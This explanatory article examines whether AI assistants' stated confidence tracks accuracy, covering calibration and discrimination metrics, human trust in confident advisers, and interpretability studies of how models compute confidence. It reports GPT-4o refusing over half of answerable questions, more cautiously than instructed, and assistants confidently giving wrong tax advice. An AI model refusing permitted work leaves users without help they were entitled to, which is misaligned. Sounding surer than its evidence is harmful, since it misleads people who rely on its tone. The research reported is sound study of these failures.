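# Whether the confidence language models express tracks their accuracy well enough to trust

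## What it means for confidence to track accuracy

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large numbers of examples and are then trained further to answer questions in conversation. Some of their answers are wrong. Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty an answer conveys, through a number or through its wording. It tracks accuracy when a reader can use it to judge how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers studied the same question in weather forecasters and people answering quiz questions long before language models existed, and most of the measures below come from that work.

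In 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? put 15 common personal finance questions to five free AI tools. Microsoft's Copilot correctly named the two main types of equity release (ways for homeowners to take money out of a house) and pointed to the risks. But when asked how to calculate capital gains tax, it quoted rates that had not applied since October 2024. Copilot had the highest mark of the five for clarity and context, 71%, but its mark for accuracy was 66%. If both answers had the same assured tone, a reader couldn't use the tone to tell the correct one from the one that would lead to a wrong tax bill. The tone may even mislead the reader, since people tend to think a confident speaker is more likely to be right, a rule of thumb known as the confidence heuristic.

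### Three things called confidence

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the token probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72 and its square root is about 0.85.

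An answer's token probability measures how likely the model was to write those words in that place, which may differ from the chance that the claim is true. It also changes with the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

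A stated percentage is the number a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. It is ordinary output text, so anyone can get one from any assistant, even one whose maker does not disclose token probabilities.

Models also express confidence through the wording of an ordinary answer. Words such as "certainly" and "I think" are epistemic markers, and a marker that signals doubt is a hedge. An answer with no marker is a plain statement. Wording has no number attached, so researchers have to assign one. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, had a separate language model score how much doubt each answer conveyed. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, used two human raters and three levels: hedged ("might"), qualified ("likely") and assertive ("definitely"). They put plain statements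 in the middle level, which is debatable because many readers would take "The rate is 18%" as certain. Results for wording depend on choices like this one.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that people who use a deployed assistant see the generated text but not the probabilities behind it, and that a percentage has to be elicited. A behaviour specification for assistants, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), makes conversational language the default way to express uncertainty. Most users therefore see only the wording, and a good result for token probabilities or stated percentages is weak evidence that they can rely on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can do well on one of these signals and badly on another.

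### Calibration and overconfidence

Suppose an assistant, which we'll call the two-level assistant, gives 100 answers and states its confidence in each as a percentage. It states 90% confidence in 80 of the answers, and 68 of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 20, and 8 of those are right.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 80%, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, with $c$ for confidence,

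$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The two-level assistant is overconfident at both levels. It is right on 85% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence and on 40% of those it gives with 60% confidence.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, when the result is positive. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from psychology. The two-level assistant answers 76 of 100 questions correctly and has a mean confidence of $(80 \times 0.9 + 20 \times 0.6)/100 = 0.84$, so it is overconfident by 8 percentage points.

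Errors in opposite directions cancel in that figure. If the assistant had got 16 of its 20 60% answers right, its accuracy would have been 84%, the same as its mean confidence. Overconfidence would be zero, with neither percentage correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancellation by taking the size of the gap in each group of answers with similar confidence and weighting it by the size of the group:

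$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across groups of answers, weighted by group size. It equals $\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} |\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m|$, where group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers and has accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and mean confidence $\text{conf}_m$. For the two-level assistant, ECE is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.08$. It is also 0.08 in the altered version, where the answers given with 60% confidence were correct more than 60% of the time. Because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, Michael and colleagues report overconfidence alongside it.

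Two papers can use the term "calibration error" for different quantities. Real confidence scores take many values, so researchers have to choose how to group them. Ten equal-width bands are common. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers given at exactly 100%, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version that needs no bands. Another variant, root-mean-square calibration error, squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use it in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, as does Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions. It gives the two-level assistant 0.10 instead of 0.08 because squaring puts more weight on the 20-point gap.

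### Discrimination

Calibration describes groups of answers. Somebody holding a single answer also wants to know whether it is one of the doubtful ones, and for that the right answers have to carry higher confidence than the wrong ones. This is discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is easier to understand as a contest between pairs. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half:

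$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means perfect separation.

The two-level assistant has 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones, which make 1,824 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 816 of them ($68 \times 12$), the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 60%. Another 912 are ties, and in the remaining 96 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Ties count as half, so AUROC is $(816 + 456)/1{,}824$, or about 0.70.

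AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, not their values. If the assistant had put 99% and 98% on the same two groups, its AUROC would still be 0.70, but it would be overconfident by almost 23 points. Because only order matters, researchers can also apply AUROC to confidence expressed in words. Sadi and colleagues got 0.56 from their three levels, barely better than chance.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it measures only how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the actual percentages. They have a point where software acts on every answer above a fixed percentage, since that percentage then has to match the answers' accuracy. The objection is weaker for a person with an hour to check a list of answers, who mostly needs to know which ones to check first.

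### The assistant that gives 76% every time

Suppose an assistant gives the same 100 answers but attaches 76% confidence to every one. All its answers fall into one group, with confidence 0.76 and accuracy 0.76, so its ECE is 0. Every pair of answers is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. The assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

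Even perfect calibration can disappear when the set of questions changes. On the 20 questions where the two-level assistant gave 60%, the constant assistant is right 40% of the time and still gives 76%. Matta and colleagues conclude more generally that calibration is a property of a confidence score and a set of questions together. If those 20 questions were the ones about tax, a user who asked only about tax would see confidence 36 points above accuracy, even though the assistant's ECE over all the questions is zero.

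The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

For the two-level assistant, the sum is $68 \times 0.1^2 + 12 \times 0.9^2 + 8 \times 0.4^2 + 12 \times 0.6^2 = 16$, and the score is 0.16. For the constant assistant, the score is about 0.18.

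| | Two-level assistant | Constant assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Mean confidence | 84% | 76% |
| Overconfidence | 8 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.18 |

So the worse-calibrated assistant has the better Brier score. A standard decomposition from weather forecasting gives the reason. Write $\overline{\text{acc}}$ for overall accuracy. When all answers in a group share the same confidence,

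$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{n_m}{N}(\text{acc}_m - \overline{\text{acc}})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\overline{\text{acc}}\,(1 - \overline{\text{acc}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is calibration error, so smaller is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right. Both assistants have an uncertainty of 0.1824. For the constant assistant, the other two terms are zero. For the two-level assistant, reliability adds 0.0100 and resolution subtracts 0.0324, which leaves 0.16.

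The calibration part is also easier to repair. Anyone with a record of past answers could read the two-level assistant's 90% as 85% and its 60% as 40%. If the pattern held on new questions, ECE would fall to 0 and the Brier score to 0.15. Relabelling the constant assistant's 76% would not help its user, because every answer would still have the same confidence.

Real models come close to the constant assistant. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. It compared the confidence the models stated by picking one of five labels with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but it had half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models were right on 28% of the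 questions, and their stated confidence, once calibrated, clustered near that figure. These are small models of an older generation, so the sizes of the differences may not carry over to current assistants, but the experiment shows that choosing a confidence signal by ECE alone can mean choosing the less informative one.

Training can also improve calibration without helping a model separate right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for right answers minus a Brier score penalty, the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model gave one of a few high confidence values whatever the question, and according to the researchers,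 training mostly shifted it from one of these values to another. Tao and colleagues likewise found, across 80 models, that good calibration did not necessarily come with good separation of right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration figures are seldom public. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none of them. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

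### How well is well enough

Confidence can track accuracy in two ways, and either can hold without the other. The percentages an assistant states can match the share of its answers that are right (calibration), and its confidence can be higher on right answers than on wrong ones (discrimination).

How much of each is enough depends on what the user does with the answers. If a user of the two-level assistant has time to check 20 of the 100 answers, checking the ones marked 60% turns up 12 errors. A user of the constant assistant can only pick 20 at random and finds about 5, so even an AUROC of 0.70 is useful. The 12 errors left among the 80 answers marked 90% may still be too many, depending on the use, though they would matter little in a pub quiz.

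Wrong answers about tax can do more harm. For Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* (2025), testers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the yearly limit on paying into this type of tax-free British savings account was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the planted mistake and gave advice that could lead a saver to break the tax rules. The specification in *SpecEval* takes such harm into account. It ranks a confident wrong answer last, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer at all, and calls for more care about uncertainty where a wrong answer would do more damage. Similarly, the greater the harm from a wrong answer compared with the benefit of a right one, the more likely the answer has to be right before it makes sense for a reader to act on it.

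## Why people take confidence as a sign of accuracy

A reader who cannot check an answer can still notice how confident it sounds. Among people, confidence is often a useful clue to accuracy. In 1995, J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen named reliance on this clue the confidence heuristic. They worked out when it should be useful with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people choose.

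### The model and its conditions

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the model with two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava has heard from her sister that one is much better. Ben knows nothing about either, and both friends would rather eat together in the worse one than fail to agree and miss the meal. Ava will probably argue for her choice more confidently than Ben argues for his. If Ben takes her confidence as a sign that she knows more, they end up in the better restaurant even if she never mentions her sister.

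In a common-interest game with asymmetric information, one outcome is best for both players, but one player has better evidence about which outcome that is. Thomas and McFadyen assumed that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence and find confident statements more persuasive than tentative ones. They proved that in such a game these two habits let the players share information efficiently and reliably reach the best outcome.

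The result depends on three conditions. First, speakers have to be more confident when their evidence is better. Thomas and McFadyen attribute this to a social norm, and Pulford and colleagues think it may be automatic, but either way the heuristic fails if most speakers don't behave like this. Second, the speaker and listener have to want the same outcome. A used-car dealer may know more about a car than the customer, but he profits from the sale even if the car soon breaks down, so the customer shouldn't put much weight on his confidence. Third, the listener has to lack the speaker's information and have no easy way to get it directly. If Ava can pass on her sister's reasons, Ben can judge those instead of her tone.

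When people's interests diverge, the confidence they express can also stop reflecting the evidence they have. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) had people state how confident they were about their scores on an IQ test before deciding whether to enter a two-player contest in which the higher score won. Men overstated their confidence when it helped to deter a rival from entering, and both men and women understated it when it helped to encourage one to enter.

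### Three experiments with unequal evidence

Pulford and colleagues gave the two members of each pair different evidence about the same question, let them talk, and had each write down an answer. Each member earned 40p if both chose the correct option, which the strong evidence pointed to, 20p if both chose the same wrong option, and nothing if they chose differently.

In the first experiment, students worked in pairs, each trying to match a police-style composite picture of a face to one of nine photographs. One student's picture was a good likeness of the target, and the other's didn't strongly resemble anyone in the photographs. They could describe their pictures to each other for up to two minutes but not show them. The second experiment used plain shapes, which are harder to discuss in detail. Participants decided which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, which was either close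 to one of them (strong evidence) or midway between them (weak evidence). The final experiment used the shapes again, but only some of the pairs talked face to face, while the others typed messages to each other from separate rooms.

| | Faces | Shapes | Shapes, face to face or typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 56 | 82 | 78 |
| Options per question | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean confidence with strong evidence | 70% | 84% | 82% |
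| Mean confidence with weak evidence | 57% | 68% | 71% |
| Pair agreed on the target | 61% | 86% | 85% |
| Pair agreed on another option | 32% | 8% | 10% |

People with better evidence were more confident, and their partners usually went along with them. In a pilot study, people who saw weak pictures of faces picked the target on only 7% of trials when they worked alone, but on 60% after talking to a better-informed partner. People who saw the good likeness did somewhat worse after talking, picking the target on 66% of trials, down from 73% alone.

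The payoffs explain part of this. In the pilot study for the shapes, people with strong evidence picked the target on 90.5% of trials and people with weak evidence on 53%. At those rates, pairs would have earned about 20p a question on average if each member had stuck to a private choice, about 31p if they had agreed on the weak-evidence member's choice, and about 38p if they had agreed on the strong-evidence member's choice. More than half of the gain therefore comes from agreeing at all, and somebody reading a chatbot's answer earns nothing for agreeing with it. But a wish to agree doesn't explain why the pairs settled on the target about ten times as often as on the other shape, so something in the conversation must have shown who had the stronger evidence.

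The order in which people spoke may have mattered as much as their words. In the final experiment, the person with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials. Participants who suggested an answer first more often also tended to prevail more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak (the correlations were about 0.4). Pairs who typed to each other had very short conversations that seldom mentioned confidence, yet they did as well as pairs who could see and hear each other. Going first is a sign of strong evidence only because people with weak evidence tend to hold back, and not everyone does. Dominant participants, and those less open to experience, were more persuasive than others when their evidence was weak.

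In all three experiments, participants rated their confidence after the discussion, when a partner's agreement might already have raised it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that knowledge prevails in such pairs than that it prevails because of confidence alone. To isolate confidence, researchers have to vary it separately from accuracy, as the studies of advisers below do.

### When the inference is sound

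Bayes' rule gives the exact condition under which confidence is evidence of accuracy. Write $H$ for the event that an answer comes with high confidence. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid H)}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid H)} = \frac{\Pr(H \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(H \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the odds that an answer is right before the listener considers how confident it sounds. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, is how often right answers come with high confidence divided by how often wrong answers do. If the ratio is above 1, high confidence raises the odds that an answer is right. If it is exactly 1, high confidence leaves the odds unchanged, and if it is below 1, high confidence lowers them, so the listener should trust confident answers less.

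Take the two-level assistant from the previous section, which got 76 of its 100 answers right. It put 90% on 68 of the 76 right answers and on 12 of the 24 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{68/76}{12/24} = \frac{0.895}{0.5} \approx 1.8$$

Before the reader sees the assistant's confidence, the odds that an answer is correct are 76 to 24, or about 3.2 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the ratio for answers marked 90% gives about 5.7 to 1, a probability of 85%. For answers marked 60%, the ratio is about 0.21, which lowers the probability to 40%. A reader is therefore right to treat this assistant's confidence as a sign of accuracy, but anyone who takes the 90% literally will overestimate how often those answers are correct.

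Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy requires discrimination, meaning that speakers are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, rather than calibration. With two levels of confidence, the likelihood ratio is the probability of sounding confident when right divided by the probability of sounding confident when wrong. It is above 1 exactly when AUROC is above 0.5. An assistant that expresses the same confidence in every answer has a ratio of 1, and so does a speaker who sounds certain about everything.

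Choosing between two speakers is harder, because they may use the same words or numbers differently. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) gives the example of two classmates who both scored 70% on their last maths test. Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. If Anna now puts her chance of solving an equation at 90% and Emma puts hers at 70%, a listener who corrects for their records should put Anna's chance at about 60% and Emma's at about 80%. Anna is therefore the worse choice despite being more confident, even though each of them may well be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong.

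How much a reader should rely on an assistant's confidence also depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a reader has good reason to think an answer is only 20% likely to be right, and the two-level assistant gives it with 90% confidence. If that confidence is as informative about answers this reader doubts as about other answers, a ratio of 1.8 raises the 20% to about 31%, so the reader should still reject the answer. Someone who knows nothing about the question can use the assistant's confidence to decide, but a ratio this small can't outweigh much contrary evidence.

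Human speakers have a ratio above 1 on some tasks but not others. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) cites earlier research in which confidence and accuracy often rose together, but sometimes only weakly, and in some studies not at all. The ratio also depends on what the speaker is confident about. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026), 503 people judged the accuracy of news headlines. Those who were confident in a specific judgment were more likely to be right about it, but those who were confident in their abilities in general tended to judge less accurately. A listener who can't tell whether a speaker is confident in this answer or just has a confident manner may be combining a useful signal with a misleading one.

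### Advisers who sound surer than they should

People don't always notice when an adviser is overconfident. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They also thought he knew more and had made more correct predictions, although both advisers were right about the same number of stocks. Two thirds would rather have hired him, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*.

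The students saw how the stocks turned out, and they may have preferred the overconfident adviser because his forecasts were usually closer to the outcome. As Sah and colleagues describe the design, both advisers always predicted the same direction and were right for 18 of 24 stocks, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points. If the advisers gave a stock a 65% and an 80% chance of rising and it rose, the 80% was closer. Somebody scoring them stock by stock would find the overconfident adviser closer 18 times out of 24, and might give too little weight to the six times he was further off. Price and Stone suggested that the students may have liked his forecasts because the higher ones were easier to tell from the lower ones. The students also seem to have had no money at stake, which gave them little reason to keep careful count.

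Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues explained the appeal of confidence differently, using experiments from 2007 and 2008 with invented eyewitness testimony. They proposed that listeners start with a "presumption of calibration", assuming that a speaker's confidence is justified until they learn otherwise, and then revise their opinion of the speaker. In the experiments, an error damaged a confident witness's credibility far more than that of a witness who had sounded unsure.

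Sah and colleagues tested when each account holds. In their first study, 184 people guessed the weights of strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess, participants received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise the guess. The four versions of the adviser had either high confidence (95% on average) or low confidence (30%), and were either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time.

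With that feedback, the confident adviser who was always wrong got the lowest credibility rating, 2.2, compared with 2.8 for the equally wrong adviser who sounded unsure. Among the advisers who were right, the confident one was rated slightly higher (4.0 against 3.7). When revising their guesses, participants moved 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's advice and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate adviser's. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved.

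The second study varied whether its 377 participants got feedback. Some got it free, some got none, and some could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets. The figures below show how far participants moved towards the advice, where 1 means adopting it completely.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
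|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row isn't statistically significant, but the other two are. Without feedback, participants followed the confident adviser almost completely, even though they rated his credibility at only 3.5, compared with 4.4 for a confident adviser whom free feedback had shown to be right. Asking people whether they trust a confident source may therefore understate how much they rely on it.

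Confidence also made participants less likely to check. When the adviser sounded unsure, 53% of them bought feedback at least once, against 35% when he sounded confident. This would be sensible if confidence were informative, just as someone with time to check 20 answers should start with the ones marked 60%. In this study, confidence had no connection with accuracy, and participants who didn't buy feedback had no way to discover that. Those who never bought any moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% towards an unconfident one, while among the buyers confidence made no difference. Participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that listeners may not correct a mistaken presumption that confidence signals accuracy, because the presumption makes them less likely to look for evidence against it.

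### Sensible inference or bias

Following a confident stranger may be reasonable, since trusting confidence works with many ordinary speakers. Participants in the experiments without feedback applied that rule, and they couldn't have known that the researchers had removed the link between confidence and accuracy. Showing that this is a bias would require evidence that people keep trusting confidence even when they have information showing it is unreliable.

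There is good evidence that people adjust their use of others' confidence in some sensible ways. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others’ confidence in social information use*, asked about 200 people to estimate the number of animals in a picture and about 200 others to predict state results in the 2020 US presidential election. Everyone then saw another participant's estimate and confidence, and could revise their own estimate. In the animal task, people who were unsure of their own estimate moved 12 percentage points further towards a confident peer than towards an unconfident one. For people who were already confident, the difference was 5 points. This roughly fits Thomas and McFadyen's third condition, since the rule is most useful to a listener who lacks information. On average, people moved 37% of the way to the peer's estimate in the animal task and 30% in the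 election task, so they still gave their own estimates more weight.

Some listeners distrust high confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, tended to take high confidence in a forecast as a sign of incompetence. They rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless the context suggested that the outcome really was highly certain. This makes sense for sports results or investments, where nobody can be sure. (Price and Stone's third experiment hinted at the opposite, since students who enjoyed thinking more liked the overconfident adviser more, but enjoying thought isn't the same as resisting a tempting answer.) Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction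 to the next. It is reasonable to look for this, because if a speaker is equally sure of everything, their confidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help listeners tell which claims are right. But confidence can also vary without tracking accuracy.

The case for bias rests on how people use advice from sources whose track record they know. Stanciu and Fiser had 60 people watch two fictional players make 120 guesses each. Participants saw the right answer each time, and after every 30 guesses they saw a summary of each player's accuracy and average confidence. They then placed bets using only the players' advice, on questions where the two disagreed. When the players were equally accurate but one was underconfident, participants should have preferred the underconfident player's advice unless the other was more than about 15 percentage points more confident. They leaned slightly towards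 the other player even when both were equally confident. When one player was overconfident, participants on average didn't correct for it, though individuals differed widely. When two equally confident players differed in accuracy, participants shifted towards the more accurate one by nearly the right amount, which shows they had been paying attention.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the same result with more advisers. In the study, 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were more or less accurate than the participant, and others were equally accurate but more or less confident. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the best use of each piece of advice and compared it with what participants did. Participants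 adjusted their reliance on each adviser according to its record, which improved their decisions, but they still fell well short of the best possible result. They gave too much weight to their own judgments and often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser to the particular answer in front of them. Telling them each adviser's characteristics didn't eliminate these errors.

Both readings are right about part of what people do. Taking confidence as evidence is a sensible starting point with an unfamiliar speaker, provided that speakers of that kind are more confident when they are right. The bias is in how people then adjust for a speaker's track record. Given free feedback, they learn fairly well whether an adviser is usually right or usually wrong. They are much worse at learning that an adviser who claims 90% confidence is right 75% of the time, and at applying that to the next answer.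 Most real advisers require this second kind of adjustment, since few are wrong every time.

### The conditions as tests for an AI assistant

Each of Thomas and McFadyen's conditions can be tested on an AI assistant. The likelihood ratio tests the link between evidence and confidence. It compares how often the assistant's right and wrong answers come with high confidence, on the kinds of questions users ask. Confidence is measured in the form the user sees, which is usually wording.

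A used-car dealer's confidence is weak evidence that he is right, because he doesn't share the buyer's interest in accuracy and gains from a sale even if he is wrong. How far to trust an assistant's confidence likewise depends on how the company built it, especially whether its training rewards sounding sure even when the answer is wrong.

Someone who already knows a little about the subject, or can open a source and read it, has other evidence to weigh against the assistant's tone. A user without such evidence relies much more on the assistant's expressed confidence, and so needs that confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better.

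The studies of advisers add a test that isn't in the original model, which is whether users discover errors easily and soon enough to revise their trust, and whether they check at all when an answer sounds certain. Someone guessing weights in a game learns of an error within seconds, while someone given a wrong tax rate may not find out until the bill arrives.

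## How a model arrives at the confidence it states

An assistant can sound more confident when its evidence is better only if something inside the model differs between its right and wrong answers and that difference affects the words or number it writes. Researchers can look for both in models whose makers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

### From the question to the number

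A language model processes text through a series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates using the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activations into probabilities for the next token. Suppose a user asks for a capital gains tax rate, the assistant replies "18%", and the user asks how sure it is. The model processes the whole conversation, including its own reply, and computes probabilities for what comes next. If "90" gets the highest probability, the model will probably write 90. This process doesn't guarantee that the 90 is related to the token probability of "18%" or to how often such answers are right.

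Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested two explanations of how a model arrives at the confidence it states. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence only when asked, using the question and the answer. The cached retrieval hypothesis is that the model forms an estimate while producing the answer, stores it in the activations next to the answer, and retrieves it when asked.

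The researchers worked mainly with trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind. The prompt contained, in order, the question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a colon after which the model wrote its rating. The model's computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it. Nothing up to the line break indicates that a rating will be requested, so any estimate of confidence there must have formed without a request.

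The researchers changed the activations at single tokens and recorded the effect on the confidence rating. In one experiment, they added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction, derived by comparing answers with high and low ratings. In another, they overwrote the answer with averaged activations, which sent the rating to its lowest level, and then restored the original activations at one token. In a third, they replaced a token's activations with an average, and in a fourth, with those from a question that had received the opposite rating.

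| Change to the activations | Effect at the line break after the answer | Effect at the colon before the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Add a confidence direction | Rating rises or falls, most at layers 21–25 | Rating rises or falls, most at layers 30–35 |
| Overwrite the answer, restore one token | Partial recovery, peaking at layer 25 | Almost full recovery, after layer 30 |
| Replace with an average | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 |
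| Swap in the opposite rating's activations | Rating moves towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Same effect, at later layers |

Making the same changes one token after the line break had no effect. The swap is the most convincing of the four, because the rating moved towards the other question's rating even though the question and answer stayed the same. The effects also appear several layers earlier at the line break than at the colon, as expected if the model stores an estimate at the line break and reads it later at the colon.

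Another experiment blocked information from passing between particular tokens. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than a control cut did, which counts against the just-in-time hypothesis. Cutting the colon off from the line break changed the rating about 21% of the time, but only with a short prompt. The cut made no difference with the full prompt, which had more than a hundred tokens between the two, perhaps because the information had other routes. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway but don't rule out others, which seems fair because most of the single changes only partly disturbed the rating. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

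The stored estimate includes information beyond the token probability. Several measures of the answer's token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. But Gemma's ratings were slightly worse than the plain average of the answer's token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75.

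### Whether the estimate affects what the model does

A stated percentage might reflect something inside the model yet have no connection with its behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models decline to answer. They first gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured confidence in the chosen option in two ways. One measure was the option's token probability, rescaled on other questions to match accuracy. The other was a rating the model stated when shown its own answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option that let the model decline.

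OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose one of four options. When a fifth option let it decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, a small gain in accuracy for so many refusals. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, which encouraged caution, although every question had one. The token probability of the model's answer in the first test predicted which questions it would decline far better than their difficulty or subject did. At a confidence of 77%, the model was about equally likely to answer or decline.

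To test whether the internal confidence signal causes the model to answer or decline, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they pushed the activations towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that the signal controls the decision. However, the researchers derived the direction of the push by comparing questions where the model's preference for answering over declining was large with those where it was small, so they may have partly pushed the model towards answering, regardless of its confidence.

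The stated ratings also predicted refusals in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token probability, although the ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even so, a user may not be able to set a model's level of caution by asking for it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only above a given confidence, it was much more cautious than instructed. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of 46%.

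### What the activations contain and the number omits

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that a model's activations carry better information about its accuracy than its stated percentage does, so the problem lies in getting that information out. They asked small open models each question 50 times to measure how often the models answered correctly, then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from activations, to estimate that share. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's estimates correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

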